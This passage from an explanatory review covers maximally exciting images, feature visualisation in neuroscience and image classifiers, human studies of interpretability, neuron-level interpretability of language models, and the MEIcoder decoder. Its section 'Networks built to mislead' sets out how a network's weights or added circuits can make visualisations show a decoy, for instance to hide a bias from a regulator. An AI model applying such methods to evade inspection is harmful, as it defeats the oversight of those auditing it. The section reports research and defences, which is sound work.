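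This analysis only works for neurons that fire when the screen is blank. A neuron that is already silent cannot fire less, so images that suppress it look the same in a recording as images that have no effect on it. The researchers therefore measured how skewed each neuron's predicted responses to photographs were, and excluded neurons that responded strongly to only a few photographs. The MEI may be a more useful summary of these sparsely firing neurons.

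For each V4 neuron, the researchers measured how similar 200,000 rendered images were to the neuron's most activating image and to its least activating image. For neurons that do not fire sparsely, these two similarities explained 23% of the variance in the predicted responses on average, compared with 4% when the researchers substituted random images for both extremes. Replacing just one extreme also made the predictions worse. For sparsely firing neurons, the two similarities explained 13%, and the least activating image contributed almost nothing.

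Two images therefore describe many neurons better than one does, but they still leave more than three quarters of the variation unexplained. Some of that is probably due to the similarity measure, which was not designed for neurons.

In neurons that do not fire sparsely, the test photograph with the lowest predicted response tended to reduce firing below the blank-screen level. But the monkeys never saw the synthesised LEIs. Although the images had equal norms, their effective contrast for a nonlinear neuron may have differed, so contrast may account for part of the suppression.

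### Preferences that change with context

An MEI is the image that excites a neuron most overall. It does not show how to change a given photograph to make the neuron fire more, and for some cells the change needed differs from one photograph to the next.

Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues (2022), in *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, measured which small change to a photograph would most increase the firing of a ganglion cell, the type of cell that carries the retina's output to the brain. Ganglion cells are called ON if they respond to an increase in light and OFF if they respond to a decrease. The team repeatedly flashed each photograph at retinas from mice and axolotls (a kind of salamander), adding a different faint checkerboard each time. They then found the change for each photograph by averaging the checkerboards, weighted by the number of spikes each evoked.

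About 14% of the mouse cells and 17% of the axolotl cells fired more when their receptive field became brighter in one photograph, and fired more when it became darker in another. In some cells, the most effective spot also moved between photographs.

An LN model cannot produce either effect. Its gradient is always the filter w multiplied by the slope of the curve g, which is never negative if the curve rises. Squaring the filter's output allows the sign to flip, but the pattern stays in the same place. A cell that adds up an ON signal from one spot and an OFF signal from another can do both. Let p and q be the light at the two spots, relative to mean grey, and let

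r = max(0, p) + max(0, −q)

In a photograph where both spots are bright, with p = q = 0.5, the OFF signal is zero, and only brightening the first spot raises the response. Where both are dark, with p = q = −0.5, the ON signal is zero, and only darkening the second spot raises it. The MEI with a norm of 1 is (0.71, −0.71), a bright spot beside a dark one. It correctly shows both preferences, but not that either can be irrelevant in a particular photograph.

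Goldin's team confirmed this explanation with a drug that blocks the signal from the light receptors to the ON pathway. In cells whose preference reversed, the ON preference persisted under the drug in only 4% of cases, while OFF preferences were largely unchanged.

The experiment also directly tested a fitted model's gradients, which is rarely done. The researchers fitted a small CNN to responses to unaltered photographs and calculated its gradient at each photograph used in the checkerboard test. These gradients matched the measured changes well, and much better than an LN model's did. A model that predicts responses accurately can therefore also have accurate gradients, at least near real photographs and for the few dozen pairs of photograph and retinal cell tested.

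A neuron's preferred image can also change with the animal's state. Franke and colleagues found in 2022 that neurons in mouse visual cortex shift their colour preference towards ultraviolet when the mouse becomes active. They traced the shift to the pupil, which widens in active mice and lets in more light, so that vision relies more on cones and less on rods. An MEI can reveal such a shift only if the model can represent it. The gain in Walker and Sinz's model cannot, because it makes every response stronger or weaker without changing which image is best.

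### Units that mix concepts

Varied images of a unit may share a simple description, such as "fur" or "these stripes at any phase". Olah and colleagues found no such description for one unit in the image classifier InceptionV1. With the diversity term, the search produced images of cats and foxes, but also of car bodies. The researchers concluded that single units may be the wrong things to study.

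Many researchers came to explain such units by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units stores unrelated concepts in the same units. Researchers train sparse autoencoders largely to separate these concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, who worked on the early studies of InceptionV1, argues that the field misread the evidence and attributes the mixed units in the network's late layers to its design and to weak tools. With a changed architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret.

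Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If that is right, the unit has one preference, and "cats and cars" was a poor name for it, much as "dog heads" was for the fur unit. Researchers could test this by showing the network a plain V and pictures of cats and cars with the V removed. A strong response to the V and weak responses to the altered pictures would support the new interpretation.

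Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A neuron that is positive for legal text and negative for recipes would count as two poles with one job each, although in the ordinary sense it mixes two concepts. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in only about 81% of neurons.

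A neuron adds its activation times a fixed list of numbers to the model's running state, so positive and negative activations push that state in opposite directions, and later layers can tell them apart. A search for the highest activation therefore describes only half of what the neuron does, and a researcher would also need to search for the lowest, as with the least exciting input (LEI).

Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough guide, and says it depends on how weak an activation still counts and on what qualifies as one job. Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

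*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Goodfire, concludes that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. Its sparsity test used a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks raised the model's prediction loss by just 2.9%.

The result looks less clear across more models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron had a single clear job, a prediction could still depend on too many of them for a person to follow.

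In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output instead of what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, but this result means that a neuron with a mixed set of triggers can have a consistent effect.

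One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, promotes the word "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. Activation maximisation also misses this effect on the output, because it searches only for inputs that activate a unit. It could find prompts about passwords and prompts about the Bible, which would make the neuron look like a mixture of unrelated concepts.

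## Do these images help people predict a unit's behaviour?

If a synthesised image shows what a unit responds to, people who study the image should be able to predict which other images will activate the unit. Researchers have tested this mainly on artificial networks, where a computer can check every prediction exactly.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to predict the activations of channels inside InceptionV1. On one side of the screen, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel, and on the other, nine that activated it least. These reference images were either photographs or feature visualisations made with the method of Olah and colleagues. In the middle were two new photographs, one from each extreme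 of the channel's activation range, and participants had to pick the one that activated the channel strongly. Chance accuracy was 50%.

In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82% of trials with feature visualisations and in 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. When they were right, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and more confidently with photographs than with feature visualisations.

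A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the images participants saw. With only one strongly activating image, they were right about 65% of the time if it was synthetic and 73% if it was a photograph. With nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating images, they were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. People who knew CNNs well did no better than lay people.

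Critics had suspected that published visualisations look clear because researchers choose the clearest ones. Borowski and colleagues therefore compared randomly chosen channels with channels that had been picked, mostly by Olah and colleagues, for their clear visualisations. Participants were slightly more accurate on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant. The experiment had ten participants, so it could have missed a real difference.

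Photographs had an advantage because the task was to predict activations for other photographs. A participant who sees only birds on branches can match the branches and be right without knowing whether the bird or the branch activates the channel. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how networks handle natural images. That is a good reason to use photographs as an aid, but the experiment does not test Olah and colleagues' claim that optimised images isolate the cause of a response.

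### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. A program took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square 90 pixels wide covered by the average colour of the pixels underneath. In one copy the square was placed where it left the activation highest, and in the other where it left the activation lowest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. For example, if the channel responds to birds and the photograph shows a bird on a branch, the correct copy is the one in which the square hides the branch.

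The team recruited 323 people online and collected data from 50 in each of five groups. Each group saw a different kind of reference image and judged channels from nine layers of InceptionV1.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or photographs mixed with visualisations | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others. In the blurred photographs, only the patch that mattered most to the channel was in focus, but even this direct hint helped no more than ordinary photographs.

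Simple rules that ignore the channel did almost as well as people. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform area. Feature visualisations therefore added about five percentage points to what people could score by guessing that objects matter. The two lead researchers did all the trials and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants, so the participants' low scores are not explained by carelessness.

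Accuracy varied much more between channels than between kinds of reference image. It was high for a channel that apparently responded to yellow and black, and close to chance for many others. It also tended to be higher when the two copies' activations differed more.

The square's fixed size and shape limited how precisely it could cover the part of an image that activated a channel, and the researchers tested only one network and one visualisation method. Fel and colleagues adapted the task for their own method and noticed that the square often covered the background, which made the choice trivial.

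### Larger networks are no easier to interpret

Units might be easier to understand in larger networks, which have more units and so less need for superposition, and in networks trained on more data, which make decisions more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with 767 units from nine networks, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images. More than 1,900 people did the two-photograph task and gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

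GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the oldest network in the study, was at least as easy to interpret as any other. With photographs as reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, but they did worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. Feature visualisations helped less than photographs in every network for which the researchers made them. The researchers made none for vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method.

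Visualisations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people substantially more than those of the ordinary version, but photographs were still far more helpful.

All these scores come from an easy version of the task, in which the two test photographs were the most extreme in the whole dataset. When the researchers repeated it for two networks with slightly less extreme pairs, taken from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy with feature visualisations fell close to chance and accuracy with photographs dropped sharply. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most strongly, but little about the rest of its range.

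Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit was active and how well people could predict its behaviour. One might have expected units that respond to only a few images to be easier to understand, since whatever drives them should be specific.

Testing people is also expensive. The researchers estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of how well people can interpret recent vision models, describes a later automated test that replaces people's judgements with a measure of how alike two images look. The test's scores correlate with the human results. Differences between networks came mainly from a minority of units that were very hard to interpret, so a network with a low average can still have many clear units.

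### Networks built to mislead

A company might want to make its network's visualisations misleading, for instance to hide a bias from a regulator who uses them to inspect the network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that this is possible in *Don't trust your eyes*. They added a small circuit containing a new unit, A, to InceptionV1. A responds to feathers in photographs, but a search for the image that activates it most produces a doughnut.

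The circuit uses two units that the network already has, F for feathers and D for doughnuts. It also includes a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a search. Two intermediate units, B and C, then decide which signal reaches A:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k has to be at least as large as any activation of D or F. Suppose k is 100, and a photograph of a feather gives F = 8 and D = 1. Since E is 1, B is max(0, −99) = 0 and C is max(0, 8) = 8, so A is 8, the same as F. During a search E is 0, so B equals D, C is 0 and A equals D. A then has the same gradient as D, so the search moves towards an image of a doughnut.

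The classifier can easily tell search images from photographs, because a search starts from noise and never passes through anything that resembles a photograph. It was right 99.49% of the time. When the researchers changed the visualisations of the network's entire last layer in this way, accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's visualisation resemble the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter that contained a picture. Switching off the random shifts, rotations and rescaling during the search did not prevent the manipulation, because the classifier still recognised the images.

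Another way to manipulate the pictures needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that feature visualisations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added units to a layer of ResNet-50, with thresholds so high that no training photograph activated them. These silent units had no effect on photographs, but they controlled the search once the activation rose beyond its natural range. All 512 units in the layer then produced nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change. The method also worked on an adversarially trained network, where it reduced accuracy by 0.14 percentage points.

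An inspector who examined the network's architecture could find these additions. In 2025 Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, described a method that leaves the architecture alone and changes only the weights. The attacker knows roughly what kind of noise the search starts from, so they can retrain the unit in just the part of image space that the search will cross. This part is a corridor from the usual starting points to a target image t of the attacker's choice. Inside it, retraining pushes the activation towards

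h(x) = C − (γ/2)‖t − x‖²

where C and γ are constants. This is a dome with its peak at t, and its gradient, γ(t − x), points straight at the target from everywhere in the corridor. With a step size of α, each step covers a fraction αγ of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 0.1, the search has covered 99.5% of the distance after 50 steps.

The retraining balances creating the dome against preserving the layer's activations on ordinary photographs. The table shows this balance for the ResNet-50 unit that detects wolf spiders. The target was a picture of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball, and CLIP measured how similar the visualisation was to it.

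| Weight on preserving activations | Network's accuracy | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.1% | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 76.1% | 0.53 |
| 0.64 | 75.1% | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 71.5% | 0.72 |
| 0.30 | 52.1% | 0.65 |

At a weight of 0.64, the attack lowered accuracy by one percentage point, and the unit could still separate wolf spiders from other pictures almost perfectly. The visualisation had the Dalmatian's eyes and fur pattern and the ball's green colour, but not the target's layout. In small networks, the method reproduced the target nearly exactly.

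Bareeva and colleagues also propose a simple defence that recovers what the unit really responds to. Looking at photographs instead is not a complete safeguard, because Nanfack and colleagues had already shown that retraining can change which photographs activate a unit most.

### Different routes through the network

Most networks have not been tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues tested whether an unmodified InceptionV1 also processes photographs and synthesised images differently. They chose units in the last layer, whose classes are known. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

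For each layer, the researchers ranked the activations that each image produced and measured how closely the rankings for two images matched. They rescaled this score so that 1 is the typical match between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the typical match between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the match between visualisations and photographs of the same class was close to 0. In those layers, a photograph of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a pizza as to a visualisation of a cat. The match improved only in the last third.

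Ordinary unfamiliarity, such as that of photographs from a new collection, does not explain the visualisations' poor scores. The team ran the same comparison on two other collections of photographs, one of which contained none of the classes the network had learned. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class within these collections matched one another much better than the visualisations had matched photographs.

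However, the measure compares activations position by position. A visualisation often fills the frame with copies of a feature, whereas a photograph tends to have one object in one place, so some of the mismatch may come from where features appear rather than which features are present. The comparison also covers only ten classes and one visualisation method.

Passing the check would not prove a visualisation right either. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. The network would process a realistic picture of a cow on grass by the normal route, but a viewer would conclude that the unit detects cows.

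### What the maximum leaves out

Better visualisations could remove some of these problems, but *Don't trust your eyes* also contains a proof that applies to any method based on maximising activation. The proof assumes that a person knows which images activate a unit most and least, and how strongly, and must predict the unit's activation for a new image.

A unit with a single input, x, is enough to show the difficulty. Let x be the amount of some pattern in the image, from 0 to 1, and consider two units:

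f₁(x) = x⁴

f₂(x) = 1 − (1 − x)⁴

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 1 |
| f₂ | 0 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1 |

Both units have a minimum activation of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualisations are identical. But f₁ barely responds until the pattern is almost complete, while f₂ responds strongly to a faint trace of it. Someone who sees only the visualisations must make the same prediction for both. At x = 0.5 the activations differ by 0.88, so the prediction is wrong by at least 0.44 for one of the units.

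The proof uses a more extreme pair, in which one unit stays at its minimum until halfway and then climbs, while the other climbs to its maximum by halfway and stays there. At the halfway point they differ by the full range, so any prediction is off by at least half the range for one of them. A person who ignores the images and always guesses the midpoint between the two extremes is never off by more than half the range. Seeing the images therefore doesn't guarantee a better prediction than this guess, or even that the person can tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

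Geirhos and colleagues proved this for units of neural networks, including trained ones, and for functions that only rise. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the guaranteed maximum error can fall from half the function's range to a quarter at best. Reliable prediction requires much stronger assumptions, such as that the unit is a straight-line function of a single input.

These are worst cases, so they do not contradict the 82% that people achieved in Borowski's experiment. People can be right about units that happen to behave as they expect, but they cannot tell from the visualisation which units those are. Nobody knows how often training produces units with misleading visualisations, but the functions in the proof are so simple that a network could easily learn them.

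If assumptions make prediction possible, units that are closer to linear should be easier to interpret. The researchers tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1, using the human scores from 2023. They started searches from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. People did better on units whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the search (correlation −0.36). But the straightness of the whole search path had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

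### Images as a source of hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues suggest using feature visualisation to explore a network and form hypotheses, and using other methods to confirm those hypotheses. They also advise researchers to look at photographs alongside the synthesised images. Olah and colleagues had already written that visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding.

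The human experiments are a harsh test of this more modest use, because participants could not check their guesses on the network, as a researcher with access to it can. If a visualisation shows yellow and black stripes, the researcher can quickly run the network on a photograph of a wasp, the same photograph in grey, and a plain yellow square. Comparing the unit's responses would show whether it needs the colours, the stripes or both.

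Such tests also expose the tampered unit A. A researcher who saw its visualisation would expect it to respond to doughnuts, but photographs of doughnuts would barely activate it. The failed test would not suggest feathers, because testing lets people reject a wrong hypothesis but doesn't supply the right one if the search missed it. The photographs that activate the unit most would show feathers, unless someone had manipulated those as well.

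### Which objections apply to MEIs?

Borowski and colleagues use "maximally exciting images" as another name for the images they tested, but their percentages may not carry over to neurons because their images were made for whole channels, whereas an MEI is made for one neuron at one place. In the condition closest to showing an MEI, people saw a single strongly activating image and were right about 65% of the time. A similar test for neurons would be easy to run, since recordings already contain responses to photographs. Participants would see a neuron's MEI and choose which of two photographs had excited the neuron more.

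Deliberate manipulation is not a concern for a mouse's neurons. But the encoding model could accidentally contain something like a silent unit, a feature that no training photograph activates and that the search exploits. A closed-loop test would reveal this error.

Researchers cannot tell from recording the neuron alone whether its MEI excites it by the same route as photographs do. A V1 neuron receives signals from many other cells, and an MEI might drive it through a combination of them that photographs rarely activate together. To test this, researchers would have to record those cells as well and compare their responses to the MEI with their responses to photographs that excite the neuron. They can run the same check on the encoding model without new recordings, because they can read every activation in its core.

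The proof applies to neurons as much as to artificial units, but the norm constraint makes MEIs slightly more informative than the images it assumes. Its images have a limit on each pixel, not on overall contrast. Take two linear units that respond to pixels a and b, each between 0 and 1:

f₁ = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − b)

f₂ = 0.1a + 0.9(1 − b)

Both units respond most to (1, 0) and least to (0, 1), with activations of 1 and 0, so these images and activations don't distinguish them. But for an all-white image, f₁ gives 0.9 and f₂ gives 0.1. With a norm constraint of 1, and pixel values measured from mean grey, the most exciting images are (0.99, −0.11) for f₁ and (0.11, −0.99) for f₂. These are scaled copies of the weights, so anyone who knows that the units are linear can predict their responses to every image.

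The poor performance of MEIs as filters in the mouse experiment confirmed that real neurons are not linear. For a nonlinear neuron, the norm constraint does not remove the problem, and a closed-loop test removes only part of it. Suppose two neurons have the response functions f₁(x) = x⁴ and f₂(x) = 1 − (1 − x)⁴, and an experimenter compares the MEI, at x = 1, with a rival image at x = 0.5. Both neurons respond more to the MEI, so both pass the test. They differ only in the size of their response to the rival, which is 0.06 for the first and 0.94 for the second. A report that most neurons preferred their MEIs leaves out this difference.

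The recordings usually include more responses than the comparison needs. Each mouse neuron's responses to the MEIs of 149 other cells and to 100 photographs also test the encoding model on images far from the neuron's peak. Predictions for images the animal has not seen still depend on the model. The proof limits what a person can infer from an MEI alone, but the model has learned from thousands of responses, and researchers can check its predictions on new photographs.

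## Why do most exciting inputs help decoders when neurons fire rarely?

A decoder reconstructs a picture from the responses of many neurons. One neuron's MEI is a poor guide to its other responses, but a decoder can combine the MEIs of thousands of neurons with their responses to the same picture. Sobotka and colleagues built such a decoder, MEIcoder, which reconstructed pictures better than five earlier methods on small datasets. They suggest that MEIs help partly because many neurons fire for only a handful of the training pictures, which gives a decoder little data for learning what their firing indicates about a picture.

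### Too many weights for too few responses

In Walker and Sinz's model of mouse V1, only 1.6% of photographs, on average, drew a response more than half as strong as a neuron's response to its MEI. *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons* (Yoshida and Ohki, 2020) reports similarly sparse firing in V1 of anaesthetised mice. Although 85% of the neurons responded to the set of 200 pictures, a typical picture activated only 2.5%. Each direction of a moving grating activated 12.5% of the neurons, so unresponsive cells don't explain the low figure for pictures. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* describes sparse activity in awake monkeys too.

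The simplest decoder is a linear map, which gives each neuron a template, weights the templates by the responses and adds them up:

x̂ = r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + … + rₙwₙ + b

Here x̂ is the reconstructed picture, rᵢ is the response of neuron i, wᵢ is its template, with one weight per pixel, and b is a constant image. Brainreader, one of the datasets Sobotka's team used, has 8,587 neurons and pictures of 2,304 pixels. A full linear map therefore has about 19.8 million weights to fit from 4,500 training pictures.

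Each pixel has 8,587 unknown weights and only 4,500 equations, so many different maps fit the training data perfectly but give different results for new pictures, as encoding models with different weights can.

Sparse firing makes the templates harder to learn. If the decoder learns by reducing the squared error, the slope of the error with respect to a neuron's template is

−2rᵢ(x − x̂)

where x is the true picture. The slope is zero whenever the neuron is silent, so those pictures do not change its template at all. If a neuron responds strongly to 1.6% of 4,500 pictures, only 72 pictures do most of the work of setting its 2,304 weights. With five such pictures, the template would mostly reflect whatever else those five happened to contain.

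Images that evoke no spikes still help to fit an encoding model. When a neuron does not fire, its Poisson loss equals the predicted response r̂, so any predicted firing is penalised. Each such image therefore helps rule out locations and features that the neuron does not respond to. Other neurons' responses also help shape the features in the shared core.

An MEI computed from this model has a value at every pixel, even if the neuron was active only a few times. It puts what the encoding model learned into a form that a decoder can use directly, but it adds no new data, because it comes from the same 4,500 pictures and responses as the decoder's training set.

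### Running the encoding model backwards

Researchers had already used encoding models for decoding without computing any MEIs. Cobos, Muhammad and colleagues (2022), in *It takes neurons to understand neurons*, recorded about 8,200 neurons per session in mice and fitted a model much like that of Walker and Sinz. To reconstruct a picture, they started from a blank image and changed its pixels by gradient descent to reduce

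Σ (fᵢ(x) − rᵢ)²

where fᵢ(x) is the model's prediction for neuron i and rᵢ is the recorded response. They blurred the gradient in every round and ran 1,000 rounds, which took about five seconds per picture. This method, encoder inversion, resembles the search for an MEI, but it looks for one image that matches the recorded responses of all the neurons. Silent neurons count too, because an image that should have excited them increases the sum.

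Cobos's team compared encoder inversion with other decoders in three ways. They measured the pixel correlation between each reconstruction and its original, and the structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. They also showed the reconstructions to mice and correlated the responses with those to the original photographs. The table shows three of the six methods.

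| Decoder | Pixel correlation | SSIM | Correlation of neural responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map with a penalty on large weights | 0.563 | 0.340 | 0.438 |
| Deep network trained to output pixels | 0.607 | 0.353 | 0.505 |
| Encoder inversion | 0.549 | 0.351 | 0.609 |

The linear map came close to the others in SSIM. Many linear maps fit the data, and a penalty on large weights selects one of them, so millions of weights and sparse firing are not enough on their own to make a linear decoder fail.

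The neural test separated the methods much more clearly. Neural responses to two sets of showings of the same photograph had a correlation of 0.908, which is the practical ceiling, and encoder inversion came closest to it. Encoder inversion also did best when the researchers showed the reconstructions to a different mouse, with a correlation of 0.58 against 0.49 for the deep network. A decoder that recovers pixels less accurately can therefore still be better at recovering the features the neurons respond to. Sobotka and colleagues scored MEIcoder's reconstructions only as images, so we don't know how well they would do in the neural test.

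### Why adding up the MEIs is not enough

A decoder could also use each MEI directly as its neuron's template, adding up the MEIs weighted by their neurons' responses. *Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity* lists several earlier decoders that did this with receptive fields instead, and notes that such linear models generally capture neurons' behaviour less well than deep networks do.

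Even for perfectly linear neurons, the sum is only a rough reconstruction. Suppose that pictures have two pixels and that two neurons have the MEIs (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which are also their filters. The picture (1, 0) produces responses of 1 and 0.8. The weighted sum is

1 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.64, 0.48)

The second pixel should be mean grey, but the sum makes it bright. Scaling the sum to a norm of 1 reduces the contrast but gives (0.96, 0.28), so the second pixel is still too bright. The two MEIs overlap, so the sum counts the first pixel twice, and the second neuron's MEI also brightens the second pixel.

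The templates that do work are (1, −4/3) for the first neuron and (0, 5/3) for the second:

1 × (1, −4/3) + 0.8 × (0, 5/3) = (1, 0)

The first neuron does not respond to the second pixel, but its template includes that pixel to cancel the other neuron's contribution. The best template for decoding therefore depends on which other neurons are in the recording, whereas an MEI depends only on its own neuron.

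In real recordings, the neurons are also nonlinear, so a response of 0.8 does not mean the picture contains 0.8 of the MEI. Each MEI also averages to mean grey, so no weighted sum of MEIs can reproduce a picture's overall brightness.

Sobotka's team illustrated the sum with simple artificial patterns. They used their encoding model to predict the neurons' responses to each pattern, then added up the MEIs, weighting each by its neuron's predicted response. The sum showed some of the patterns' basic features, while MEIcoder recovered their exact shapes, although it had been trained only on photographs. The predicted responses contained no noise, which made the task easier than decoding recorded responses.

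### How MEIcoder combines the MEIs

MEIcoder keeps the idea of overlaying MEIs but lets a network learn how to combine them. For the Brainreader data, it works as follows:

1. For each neuron, it joins the response to an embedding, a list of 32 numbers that belongs to that neuron and changes during training. A one-layer network, which all the neurons share, turns these 33 numbers into a context map with one value per pixel.
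2. It multiplies the context map, pixel by pixel, by the neuron's MEI, which was computed beforehand. The result is the neuron's neural map.
3. It compresses the 8,587 neural maps into 480 by forming 480 different weighted sums. In each sum, a neuron has the same weight at every pixel.
4. It runs the 480 maps through a six-layer CNN, the core, which outputs the picture.

In symbols, the neural map is

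Hᵢ = Mᵢ ⊙ g(rᵢ, eᵢ)

where Mᵢ is the MEI, eᵢ is the embedding, g is the one-layer network and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Suppose that a picture has four pixels, the MEI is (0, 0.8, −0.6, 0) and the context map is (5, 2, 2, 7). The neural map is then (0, 1.6, −1.2, 0). Because an MEI is close to zero outside the receptive field, the neuron can contribute almost nothing there, whatever the context map contains.

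Judging by the layer sizes, MEIcoder has slightly more weights in total than the linear map, with about 16.4 million in the core and 4.5 million in the first three steps. But each neuron has only 512 weights of its own, 32 in its embedding and 480 for the compression, compared with 2,304 in the linear map. The core applies its filters at every location, so each training picture gives a filter 2,304 places to learn from. Several mice can also share a core, with steps 1 to 3 fitted separately for each animal.

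Training adjusts everything except the MEIs, using a weighted combination of two losses. The first, with a weight of 0.9, rewards structural similarity:

L = −log((SSIM + 1)/2)

A reconstruction with an SSIM of 0.4 has a loss of 0.36, and a perfect one has a loss of 0. Squared error would favour blur. If a pixel is equally likely to be 1 or −1, guessing 0 gives an average squared error of 1, while guessing either 1 or −1 gives an average of 2. A decoder that is unsure which side of an edge is light therefore minimises its squared error by making both sides grey.

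The second loss, with a weight of 0.1, is adversarial. As in a GAN, a second CNN scores each picture. Its output D is near 1 for pictures that look real, and MEIcoder's adversarial loss is (D − 1)². The second CNN is trained only on pictures from the same dataset, so it is a much weaker image prior than a generator trained on millions of pictures.

### Results on three datasets

Sobotka's team tested the decoders on three datasets:

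- **Brainreader** comes from the recordings by Cobos's team. Sobotka and colleagues describe the neurons as V1 cells, but the original recordings also covered three neighbouring visual areas.
- **SENSORIUM 2022** has 8,372 neurons from one mouse, pictures of 792 pixels and about 5,000 pictures for training and validation.
- **Synthetic cat V1** comes from a detailed simulation of cat cortex, with 46,875 neurons, 45,000 training pictures and only 400 pixels per picture.

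The competing methods included encoder inversion and two networks, MonkeySee and CAE, that learn to turn responses directly into pixels. The other two, MindEye2 and the energy guided diffusion method of Pierzchlewicz and colleagues, use pretrained image generators. MindEye2 was designed for human fMRI. Each pair of numbers gives the SSIM and then the pixel correlation.

| Decoder | Brainreader | SENSORIUM 2022 | Synthetic cat V1 |
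|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder inversion | 0.321 / 0.611 | 0.288 / 0.453 | 0.771 / 0.833 |
| Energy guided diffusion | 0.256 / 0.495 | 0.256 / 0.365 | 0.640 / 0.667 |
| MonkeySee | 0.232 / 0.565 | 0.185 / 0.338 | 0.607 / 0.723 |
| CAE | 0.256 / 0.638 | 0.287 / 0.539 | 0.637 / 0.792 |
| MindEye2 | 0.277 / 0.560 | 0.210 / 0.471 | 0.559 / 0.757 |
| MEIcoder | 0.400 / 0.679 | 0.331 / 0.503 | 0.774 / 0.777 |

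MEIcoder beat the next best method in SSIM by 25% on Brainreader and 15% on SENSORIUM 2022. On the cat data it effectively tied with encoder inversion, which had clearly higher pixel correlation. CAE had the highest pixel correlation on SENSORIUM 2022.

Another measure, two-way identification, is how often a reconstruction's features are closer to those of the true picture than to those of another picture. The features come from AlexNet, an image classifier, and guessing gives 50%. With features from a fairly late layer, MEIcoder scored 99.0% on Brainreader, against 89.6% for encoder inversion.

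The SSIM comparison somewhat favours MEIcoder because it trained on an SSIM-based loss, whereas encoder inversion optimises the match to neural responses. But MEIcoder also led on Brainreader in pixel correlation, a metric neither method trains on. Both methods used the same kind of encoding model, so MEIcoder's lead does not come from a better model of the neurons.

Training MEIcoder on several mice and then adjusting it to one of them helped on one dataset but not the other. SSIM rose from 0.400 to 0.424 with eight Brainreader mice but fell from 0.331 to 0.318 with five SENSORIUM mice.

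MEIcoder reconstructs corners and high-contrast edges well but gradual shading poorly. Sobotka and colleagues attribute this to V1, where most neurons respond to edges and few to uniform surfaces. When an image had dense, fine texture in one small area, the whole reconstruction was poor, especially with SENSORIUM data.

### How many neurons and pictures it needs

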